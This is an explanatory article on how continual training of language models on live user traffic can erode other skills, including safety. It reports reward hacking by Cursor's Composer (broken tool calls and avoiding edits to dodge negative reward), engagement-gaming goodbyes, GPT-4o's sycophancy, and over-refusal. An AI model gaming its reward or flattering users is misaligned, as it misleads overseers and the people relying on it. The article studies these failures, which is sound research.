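# Interference between tasks when language models are adapted on unfiltered deployment data

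## How learning one task can damage another

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A single deployed model has to write code, edit letters, give advice and refuse to help with crimes. Its developer may want to keep training it on deployment data, which are the recorded prompts, replies, follow-up messages, ratings, and edits that users accepted or rejected. These data are unfiltered if nobody has selected users, topics or feedback for quality or safety.

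Training a model on one task can change its performance on another. Researchers call this interference, and mostly use the word for harmful changes. An update that improves a model's programming may worsen its prose, or make it more willing to explain how to build a weapon. A little calculus is enough to describe the basic mechanism, which researchers encountered decades before anyone deployed a language model.

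### Shared weights and the first experiments

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals as they pass through it. Tasks such as coding and refusing requests don't have separate blocks of weights, so a change that helps one task also alters weights that the other uses. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviewed the first decade of work on this problem and traced it to this sharing of weights, which also lets a network generalize to examples it has not seen.

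McCloskey and Cohen gave the best-known demonstration in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the sums that contain a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five passes over the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Performance fell at first even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both lists.

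Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt, severe loss of an earlier skill or behaviour after training on something new. People also forget old material when they learn new material, but French notes that they forget it gradually. Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case of the stability–plasticity dilemma, which Carpenter and Grossberg described in 1987. A learning system has to respond to new input without letting that input destroy what it has already learned.

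Early work also showed that a network that seems to have lost a skill completely can sometimes relearn it very quickly, so a score of zero does not prove that the weights retain nothing. Later work, however, found cases where the loss went deeper. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain. Language is such a domain, and every large language model is first trained on a great deal of it. This gives us reason to expect milder forgetting than in the addition experiment, though some forgetting still occurs.

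### The effect of a single training step

Training needs a score to improve. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the developer wants, and lower is better. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its entry:

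new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Now take two tasks, A and B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the current weights. A step on task A alone moves the weights by −η g_A. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its own gradient multiplied, entry by entry, with the movement of the weights, and then summed. This sum of products is the dot product. For task B it gives

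change in B's loss ≈ −η g_A · g_B

If the two gradients point broadly the same way, the dot product is positive and B's loss falls, even though the model saw no examples of B. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and B's loss rises. If they are perpendicular, B's loss does not change to first order. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, derive the same expression for an arbitrary update direction and note that the error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

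In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define interference as a negative dot product between two examples' gradients, and transfer as a positive one. Since g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A, both relations are symmetric. If a coding example damages refusal at some point in training, a refusal example damages coding at the same point.

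A model with two weights can illustrate the effect on a batch, the group of examples used in one step. Task A is coding, with gradient (1, 0), and task B is refusing harmful requests, with gradient (−0.5, 0.5). The learning rate η is 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is −0.5, so a step on a batch of only coding examples lowers the coding loss by 0.1 and raises the refusal loss by 0.05.

Suppose now that a share w of the batch consists of refusal examples. The batch gradient is the weighted average (1 − w)(1, 0) + w(−0.5, 0.5), which comes to (1 − 1.5w, 0.5w). Its dot product with B's gradient is w − 0.5, and so

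change in refusal loss ≈ 0.1 × (0.5 − w)

The same calculation for coding gives −0.1 × (1 − 1.5w).

| Refusal examples in the batch | Change in coding loss | Change in refusal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.100 | +0.050 |
| 10% | −0.085 | +0.040 |
| 50% | −0.025 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.0125 | −0.025 |

When refusal examples make up a tenth of the batch, refusal still gets worse, at four fifths of the rate it would with none. It holds steady only when they make up half the batch, and coding then improves at a quarter of its original speed. When they make up more than two thirds, coding starts to get worse.

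The break-even share depends on the gradients at that moment, so it won't always be one half. A model that already refuses well has a low refusal loss and usually a small refusal gradient. If B's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, (−0.05, 0.05), a pure coding step does a tenth of the damage, 0.005. But the refusal examples also counteract that damage much more weakly, and the break-even share rises to about 91%. A behaviour the model already performs well therefore degrades little per step, but a modest share of its own examples does little to protect it, at least until it has degraded enough for its gradient to grow.

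### Mixed batches, sequences and helpful transfer

The table describes interference within a mixed batch, where both tasks influence each training step. Researchers study this as part of multi-task learning, and call the result negative transfer when training the tasks together makes one of them worse. Patapati and Noronha (2025), in *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning*, measure interference with a coefficient equal to the negative cosine of the angle between two task gradients. It ranges from −1 for perfect agreement to 1 for direct opposition and does not depend on the gradients' lengths. In the example, the coefficient for coding and refusal is about 0.71.

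Forgetting, by contrast, is measured over a sequence: the model learns task B, then trains on task A, and the developer compares its performance on B before and after training on A. Singh and colleagues define forgetting on a task as the model's best accuracy at any point in the sequence minus its accuracy at the end. If a model refused 97% of harmful test requests at its best and refuses 89% after its latest update, its forgetting is eight percentage points. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a related measure, backward transfer, which is the final score on each earlier task minus the score right after the model learned it, averaged over those tasks. A negative value means forgetting. The same paper defines forward transfer as the gain over the original model on a task that the model has not trained on yet.

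The order of training examples matters only because gradients change as the weights move. The formula alone gives order no role. Nine pure coding steps followed by one pure refusal step raise the refusal loss by 9 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.40, and ten steps on batches with 10% refusals raise it by 10 × 0.04 = 0.40. In practice, a higher loss usually brings a larger gradient, so refusal examples in a mixed batch do more to reduce the refusal loss as it rises. When the coding steps all come first, nothing counters the rise until the refusal examples return.

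In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two lists that paired the same cues with different answers, along with a signal for which list applied. The network learned both lists when it trained on them together, but lost the first when it trained on them one after the other. A similar pattern appears in the pre-training of language models. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which further training on a new body of text matched full retraining when the text arrived as a mixture of domains, but gave poor results when it arrived one domain at a time.

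When a task is rare, training on a mixture of tasks can resemble training on them in sequence. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a mixture of simple regression tasks and withheld one rare task for up to 1,280 steps between appearances, while keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned the rare task at each appearance and lost it before the next, while wider networks kept it. This loss looks a lot like forgetting, even though the rare task was part of the training mixture throughout. Harmful requests may be this kind of rare task in a developer's traffic.

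Giving every task its own network would prevent interference, but it would also prevent learning on one task from improving another. Riemer and colleagues point out that sharing fewer weights reduces the potential for both interference and this helpful transfer. A developer who trains refusal in a separate network loses whatever a better general grasp of language would have added to it, such as recognizing a harmful request disguised in a new way.

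### How developers train a language model, and how they measure safety

For a language model, a task is always a distribution over text, and developers have a few standard ways to shift it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers by raising the probability of each token in them. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often leave the original weights fixed and train an adapter, most commonly LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has about 65,000. Training an adapter changes fewer weights, but if all tasks train the same one, the dot product of their gradients still determines whether training on one task helps or harms another.

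Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, restate the formula for these settings. When the model takes a training step on one token, its log-probability of another token in another context changes by η times the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The minus sign disappears because higher values are now better. Other fine-tuning objectives, including reinforcement learning, amount locally to weighted sums of such terms, so the same account covers them. Ren and colleagues also built an approximation that uses only forward passes, without gradients, and it tracked the measured change after one step.

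Developers measure how much an update has changed a model by comparing it with a reference model, the frozen and tested version they started from. They usually use the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two are identical. If the reference model refuses a certain request 95% of the time and the updated model refuses it 80% of the time, the KL divergence for that one choice is about 0.09.

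The measured KL divergence depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If the affected requests make up 1% of traffic and nothing else changes, the average over all traffic is below 0.001, and the update looks harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that if the original model was already optimal for a given safety skill, the loss of that skill equals the KL divergence on the prompts that exercise it. Those prompts may look nothing like the prompts in the training data.

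Safety is usually measured by two rates. The harmful-compliance rate, which papers usually call the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. Both are needed, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero but is useless. It is also hard to change one rate without changing the other. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when harmless prompts were paired with refusals instead of helpful answers, the gradients were concentrated in fewer directions, with a concentration score of 0.57 compared with 0.29 for helpful answers. Part of a refusal example's effect on the weights therefore comes from the refusal text, regardless of the prompt. The refusal text explained only part of the pattern seen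 with harmful prompts, but the result suggests that a developer who adds refusals to a batch to protect safety may teach the model to refuse more in general.

### What the one-step formula leaves out

The gradient dot product describes one small step from one set of weights. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tested how well it predicts forgetting over a whole training run, using a small model of a physical network. As the second task changed from a copy of the first to its exact opposite, the gradients went from aligned to opposed and forgetting increased. Results varied more for the cases in between, and the paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic, not a full theory of forgetting.

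The gap is widest where a developer would most like reassurance. If the old task sits exactly at its optimum, its gradient is zero, and the formula predicts no damage from any update whatsoever. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, works out what happens instead. With Δ for the total movement of the weights and H for the curvature of the old task's loss averaged along the way, forgetting is

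½ Δᵀ H Δ

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and it differs by direction. Moving the weights along a flat direction leaves the loss unchanged, but the loss rises with the square of the distance moved along a sharply curved one, so ten equal steps do a hundred times the damage of one. For the standard loss of language models, Störk shows that forgetting on a fully learned task equals the KL divergence between old and new predictions on that task's data, the relation that Springer and colleagues use for safety skills.

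Springer and colleagues argue that training on an unrelated task can drift into the few directions on which a model's safety depends, even if the update starts out perpendicular to them. This happens because the gradient changes along the path, and under their conditions the drift grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, and so at least with the fourth power of time. This is a theorem about early training under idealized assumptions, and how often real updates meet its conditions is an empirical question. The theorem does explain how a run could look safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

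*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests that developers cannot preserve a model's safety just by dropping the harmless training examples whose gradients conflict most with it. The researchers fine-tuned on the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting ones and a random selection, and safety broke to a comparable degree each time. They conclude that strong conflict is enough to cause the damage but is not necessary for it.

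Ren and colleagues distinguish between collision and erosion. In collision, a few updates conflict strongly with something the model is sure of. Suppose the model gives 95% probability to a refusal as its next word, but the training answer begins with a word that it gave 1%. Their measure of an update's force, which runs from 0 to 2, is then about 1.9. For a word that the model already expected with 95% probability, it is close to zero. In erosion, many updates each conflict slightly and the effects add up. Filtering out the worst examples deals with collision but can leave erosion untouched. A strongly negative dot product measured before training is therefore a useful warning sign, but a value near zero doesn't rule out interference, so the developer still has to test the model afterwards.

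### Why live traffic is harder than the standard tests

Most research on forgetting trains a model on a sequence of separate tasks with known boundaries. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates on three benchmarks that are common for language models: four text-classification datasets, a longer series of 15 tasks, and TRACE, which includes question answering, code and mathematics. Many methods for reducing forgetting rely on knowing the task boundaries, whether they replay old examples, project the conflicting part out of an update, or use gating to send each task to its own parameters.

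Live traffic has no task labels or marked boundaries between tasks. A coding question, a love letter and an attempt to extract a poison recipe can arrive in the same second or in one conversation. The closest research setting is online task-free continual learning. *LargeMonitor* (2026) defines this as a setting where the learner sees each example once and gets no task labels or information about when or how the data shift. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) adds blurry boundaries, where one task gradually gives way to the next.

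A protective method can lose most of its advantage when the boundaries between tasks are removed. *DRIFT* (2026) tested this on graph data, which consists of items and the links between them. On one dataset, the best protective method beat training with no protection by 43.3 percentage points when tasks changed sharply. The lead shrank to 16.4 points when neighbouring tasks blended into each other, and to 5.5 when 30% of the stream was mixed throughout. The researchers infer that much of the benefit had come from the task structure provided in the test. These were not language models, so the numbers may not carry over, but the concern still applies because a developer's stream looks more like the blended versions.

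When data has no natural borders between tasks, the measured amount of forgetting depends partly on where someone chooses to draw them. Korte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network that changed slowly along a fixed path, and divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks with the same total compute. Dividing it more finely changed which stretches of the path the network retained, and reversing the order of the tasks reversed the pattern. They also predict that if training ignores the borders, moving them will change the forgetting score but not the loss on each example, because the score averages over the segments the evaluator chose. Two developers could therefore report different amounts of forgetting for the same model if one divided the traffic by month and the other by topic.

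How much one task damages another also depends on their shares of the batch. In the two-task example, the refusal loss rises by 0.040 per step when refusals make up 10% of the batch. If a new coding product brings in enough programmers to cut that share to 1%, the loss rises by 0.049 per step, though no user has changed behaviour and no new kind of request has appeared. A wave of hostile probing would raise the share of refusals, and coding would improve more slowly. A developer who trains on raw traffic does not adjust these shares, so the mix of users sets the balance between tasks.

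The correct answers to a task can also change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* distinguishes the arrival of new domains from drift, in which the task stays the same but the world changes, and considers drift more common in deployed systems. A model should overwrite facts that have gone out of date, so losing an old answer is not always damage. Telling correction from damage requires knowing which old behaviours should survive, and deployment traffic doesn't come with labels for that either.

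## What user traffic contains and what its feedback rewards

The user's reaction is the closest thing to a label in live traffic. A programmer keeps or deletes a suggested edit. Someone who dislikes an answer complains or rephrases the question, and a few people press a feedback button. A developer can turn these reactions into a training score, and at least one company does this several times a day.

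### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor's code editor has a built-in model, Composer, that reads files, runs commands and writes code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer by reinforcement learning on live use. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which can reproduce the computer quite well but have trouble reproducing the person who gives the instructions. In live traffic, real people give the instructions.

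Each cycle begins with software in the editor that records what users do with Composer's output. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including an in-house benchmark called CursorBench, and deploys it if no score has dropped significantly. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough to keep training on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the model learns from its own answers rather than an older version's. Even then, the reward is noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

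In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The model has also been superseded. Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, and had released Composer 2.5 by May (Chowdhry, 2026, in *Cursor*). None of the three measures concerns prose, advice or refusals, so they provide little evidence about interference between tasks as different as these.

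Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures. Part of the reward also came from Composer's edits, and code it never wrote could not count against it, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

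In a simplified reward scheme, an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. If the model has a 40% chance of getting an edit accepted, the edit earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question is the better choice. Similar reasoning would apply to refusals in a general assistant. If a refusal earns 0, training will favour refusing any harmless task that is hard for the model. If it instead earns whatever score the disappointed user gives, training will favour compliance, including with harmful requests.

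Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with live users than on a benchmark, and that each hack works as a bug report. This holds only to the extent that users want what the developer wants. For example, a user who asks for malware and gets it will keep the code and not complain.

### A public chatbot and its hostile users

Few companies publish their traffic, but Meta was an early exception. In August 2022, it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website for adults in the United States. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 of the resulting conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* and trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on the data.

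Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, they describe about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, and 26% of conversations were adversarial. They call the cut-off relatively arbitrary, and the share also depends on who uses the system. A small trial that recruited users through advertisements, before the press covered the launch, had far fewer hostile conversations. A developer therefore can't assume that three in ten of its own users will be hostile, or that the proportion will stay the same from month to month.

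Three paid raters judged each sampled message. They rated 75% of users' messages good in standard conversations and 45% in adversarial ones. The difference was smaller for the bot's messages, at 85% and 77%. The bot's inappropriate replies were rare, but four times as common in adversarial conversations (2.4% against 0.6%).

Users reacted to only about 4.5% of the bot's replies, and their reactions were weak evidence of quality. Raters judged 89.7% of the liked replies to be good, compared with 82.5% of those that drew no reaction and 45.8% of those that users flagged as inappropriate. Malice explains little of the disagreement over flagged replies, since raters judged 50% of them to be good in adversarial conversations and 44% in standard ones. People disagree about what is offensive, and some press the wrong button.

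Xu and colleagues next compared ways of training on this material, using a version of the model with 3 billion weights. They scored its replies with a reward model, which predicts whether a rater would call a reply good. The original chatbot scored 83.3%. Adding all the users' messages to its training data lowered the score to 79.0%, and training it on all the bot's own replies raised it only to 84.2%. The score rose to 90.4% when the reward model first labelled every reply as good or bad, and training then encouraged the good ones and discouraged the bad. A second round raised it to 94.5%. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the same reward model supplied the labels and the final score. But human raters judged 94.4% of the full-sized model's replies good after three rounds of this training, compared with 85.3% for the original. The test used only contexts without safety problems.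 The training data was also partly filtered, because Xu and colleagues had dropped liked replies from users who sent unsafe messages.

Training on the reward model's labels made the small model better at conversation but no safer. In the most hostile contexts, the share of its replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, even though the reward model had itself been trained on safety examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward mixed safety with too many other qualities, and that some of the replies labelled good were unsafe.

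The researchers repaired the damage by training on constructed examples that paired a hostile context with a polite change of subject. When the polite reply was always the same sentence, safety in the most hostile contexts rose to 99.4%, but the model used the sentence so often in other contexts that its quality score fell to 39.7%. The best compromise was to vary the wording and also train the model not to give such replies in harmless contexts. With this approach, 99.6% of replies were safe and the quality score recovered to 90.4%. Both parts of the method needed real traffic, because the researchers took the hostile contexts from hostile users' conversations.

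Those conversations also improved the separate classifier that screened the bot's replies. On deployment data, its F1 score for detecting unsafe messages, which combines the share it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. This overstates the improvement because the old classifier had already screened this traffic, so the unsafe replies left in it were those it had missed. The score barely changed on three older test sets, but it fell from 86 to 79 on a fourth, made up of deliberately difficult messages from a different population.

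### What people write after a reply

Since so few users press a button, developers also look for feedback in the user's next message. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) drew 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and used a language model to sort them. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. A manual check found that most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

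How common feedback is in user traffic depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the second user message of 30 of them. They counted rephrased questions and requests for clarification as negative feedback. A user who asks for labels on the axes of a chart may be complaining about the chart or moving on to the next step, and feedback can appear rare or common in the same data depending on which reading the developer chooses.

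Peng and colleagues also found a small group of complaints that would teach a model the wrong behavior, because the user was objecting to a correct refusal of a sensitive request. They had a language model look for such cases and corrected 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000, roughly 0.3%. To measure the effect of the corrections, they trained a reward model with and without them and tested it on choosing between two replies, where guessing would score 50%.

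| Type of prompt | With the 572 corrections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request, helping is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |

Without the corrections, the reward model usually preferred compliance with a harmful request, and its scores for chat and code would not have revealed the problem. Peng and colleagues present the corrections as an improvement, and the average over the first two rows did rise from 62.8% to 81.2%. But the score on harmless requests fell by 25 points, so a language model trained on the corrected reward might refuse too often. The researchers used the corrected reward to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, but none of the six tests refusals.

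Users' approval can also mislead. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to compare 1,000 prompts whose answers had drawn praise with 1,000 random prompts. The prompts with praised answers were slightly more toxic, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. On reading the messages, the researchers found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. Some were trying to talk the model out of its safety training, known as a jailbreak, and used praise to keep the attempt going.

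However, refusals were not a common cause of complaint. They made up less than 3% of replies and were no more frequent among answers that drew complaints than among others. This fits the tiny number of labels Peng and colleagues had to correct. Those few labels probably mattered so much because little else in the data concerned refusals.

Users who complain often say what was wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot convey, and methods such as self-distillation try to use that information. In a simpler approach, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, then trained Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on the rewrites. With WildChat data, Vicuna's score rose from 6.09 to 6.86 on a set of short questions but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on a set of longer, more complex requests. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same prompts without seeing the complaints, training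 Vicuna on those answers instead raised both scores, to 6.38 and 28.0. One explanation they offer is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but hurts when users have already spelled out what they want.

### When approval becomes the target

Meta has tested rewarding a model for pleasing its users. Users of its assistant can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They had some reason to trust the signal, because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts.

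They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% at a weight of 0, 2.0% at 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.3.

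Users often leave a heart as a conversation closes, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version therefore began ending conversations, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain meant 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, while about 2,080 more of those replies contained "bye".

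The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the moderate weight and by 16% at the high one, and the safety score fell in both cases. The hearts reward conflicted with the safety reward because users seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter hostile examples out of the reward model's training data with a lightweight safety classifier, but this hardly reduced the bias against valid refusals, so they left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

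Hearts also come disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing, and the largest gains in the A/B test were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The training signal therefore contained a lot of information about companionship and almost none about factual accuracy. It still changed weights that also produce factual answers, which can cause interference that no individual user intended.

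Another team at Meta kept user reactions out of reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filtered the traffic for safety and privacy, thinned out near-duplicates and let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations. Paid annotators provided the main reward. The team used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning.

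There are several reasons to be cautious about training reward models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that preceded it, so a reward model trained on these ratings undervalues clarifying questions. Ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, where people and bots exchange pleasantries. The balance of positive to negative ratings differs so much between topics, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model can predict ratings well from the topic alone, ignoring the reply.

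Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement in A/B tests. The exception, version 12, shows that a curated reward can fail too. Its win rate against its predecessor, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal test conversations, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then treated any win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting. Like Cursor, the team found that fresh data helped. Training on prompts from the latest model's traffic produced 10.6% more use per active user than training on prompts from earlier versions.

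Specializing in social chat seems to have weakened the model's other skills. Even with Llama's own training data mixed back in, version 7 scored 66.6% on a set of short programming problems and 50.5% on competition mathematics, compared with 86.0% and 68.0% for the Llama model that Nie and colleagues give as its baseline. Version 7 was the last before the public launch, so the loss came mainly from tuning for conversation and not from the public's messages. False refusals on user traffic dropped from over 20% to under 5% by version 15. The team tracked a dozen such metrics from version to version, but not how often the model complied with harmful requests, so it is hard to tell how much of that drop came from better judgement and how much from permissiveness.

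User traffic can shape features of a model's replies that the reward doesn't measure. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, but the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so a developer has to clean the prompts as well as the reward model's input.

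The best-known failure of this kind is the update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists effects beyond flattery, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and the withdrawal took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

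OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward. Han and colleagues' weights show how easily this can happen. Before they added hearts, helpfulness had 70% of the total weight. Adding hearts with a weight of 0.3 cut that share to 54%, although the helpfulness reward itself was unchanged.

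OpenAI had warning signs before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, recounts that offline tests missed the problem and some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because the A/B test results were good. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval, because flattery raises both the test result and the training reward. OpenAI also acknowledged that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that its safety work had not focused primarily on this use. The same amount of flattery does more harm when more users are relying on the model for major life decisions.

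### Filtering by user or by message

A developer can try to remove hostile or careless feedback message by message or by excluding whole users. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared these two approaches in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They took messages that trusted raters had marked safe or unsafe, assigned them to simulated users and made half of those users trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. They then used about 200 of these labelled messages to train a small classifier to recognize unsafe text.

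To filter by message, the researchers split the data into parts and, for each part, trained a classifier on the others and used it to predict the labels in that part. They dropped every message where the prediction differed from the user's label. To filter by user, they calculated how often each user disagreed with the classifier and dropped all data from users above a threshold. The combined method removed the users who disagreed most often, then filtered the remaining users' messages individually. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test data.

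| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who mostly reverse the labels | Trolls who post only subtly unsafe text and call it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of who is trolling | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against trolls who reverse labels, the combined filter removed most of the damage. Excluding whole users threw away the fifth of the trolls' labels that were correct, and judging messages one at a time ignored what a user's other messages revealed. A softer method scores each message as

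score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's messages)

Here trust is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, and α is the weight on the individual message rather than the user's average. With α at 0.5, a message with a trust of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's average is 0.9, but only 0.4 if it is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would keep the message in the first case and drop it in the second. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, this kind of score identified poor-quality messages better than a filter based on each message alone.

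All three removal filters did harm when trolls posted only subtly unsafe text and labelled it safe. The training data then contained no correctly labelled examples of such text, so the classifier treated the trolls' labels as correct and discarded some of the honest users' labels. A user who gets a model to write something harmful in innocuous language and then praises the answer produces similar data. The experiment used a tiny classifier and simulated users, so error rates would differ for a large language model. The underlying problem would remain, because a filter that learns from the traffic it is cleaning cannot correct an error that all the relevant examples share.

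Filters also discard good data. The combined filter removed 83% of the bad examples from trolls who reversed labels, but 46% of the examples it removed were good. For BlenderBot, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Filtering out noisy users raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%, while training on about 23,000 judgements from paid raters gave 88.8%. The test favoured the paid raters' data because it measured agreement with other paid raters, but filtering still improved accuracy much less than using the smaller, carefully labelled set.

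Selecting prompts can also distort the mix of tasks. When Nie and colleagues tried to find difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average reward, they overrepresented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. The reward model systematically gave long conversations lower scores, regardless of difficulty. The team switched to choosing the prompts whose sampled answers varied most in score.

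Excluding hostile users harms safety most, because they write the prompts that a model needs to practise refusing. Without those prompts, refusals make up a smaller share of each training batch, which in the two-task example meant that refusal degraded faster. A developer can avoid this by keeping the hostile prompts, ignoring their writers' feedback, and getting the labels from a trained rater or a safety classifier. Xu and colleagues did something close to this when they put polite deflections into BlenderBot's hostile conversations.

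It is also possible to correct feedback without discarding it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, start from the fact that users are more reliable about some replies than others. A missed instruction is easy to spot, while two reasonable answers may divide opinion. Their method uses a small set of trustworthy labels to estimate two error rates for each reply: μ, the chance that a user marks it down although it is good, and ν, the chance that a user approves it although it is bad. It then replaces the recorded reaction r, which is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, with

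corrected label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

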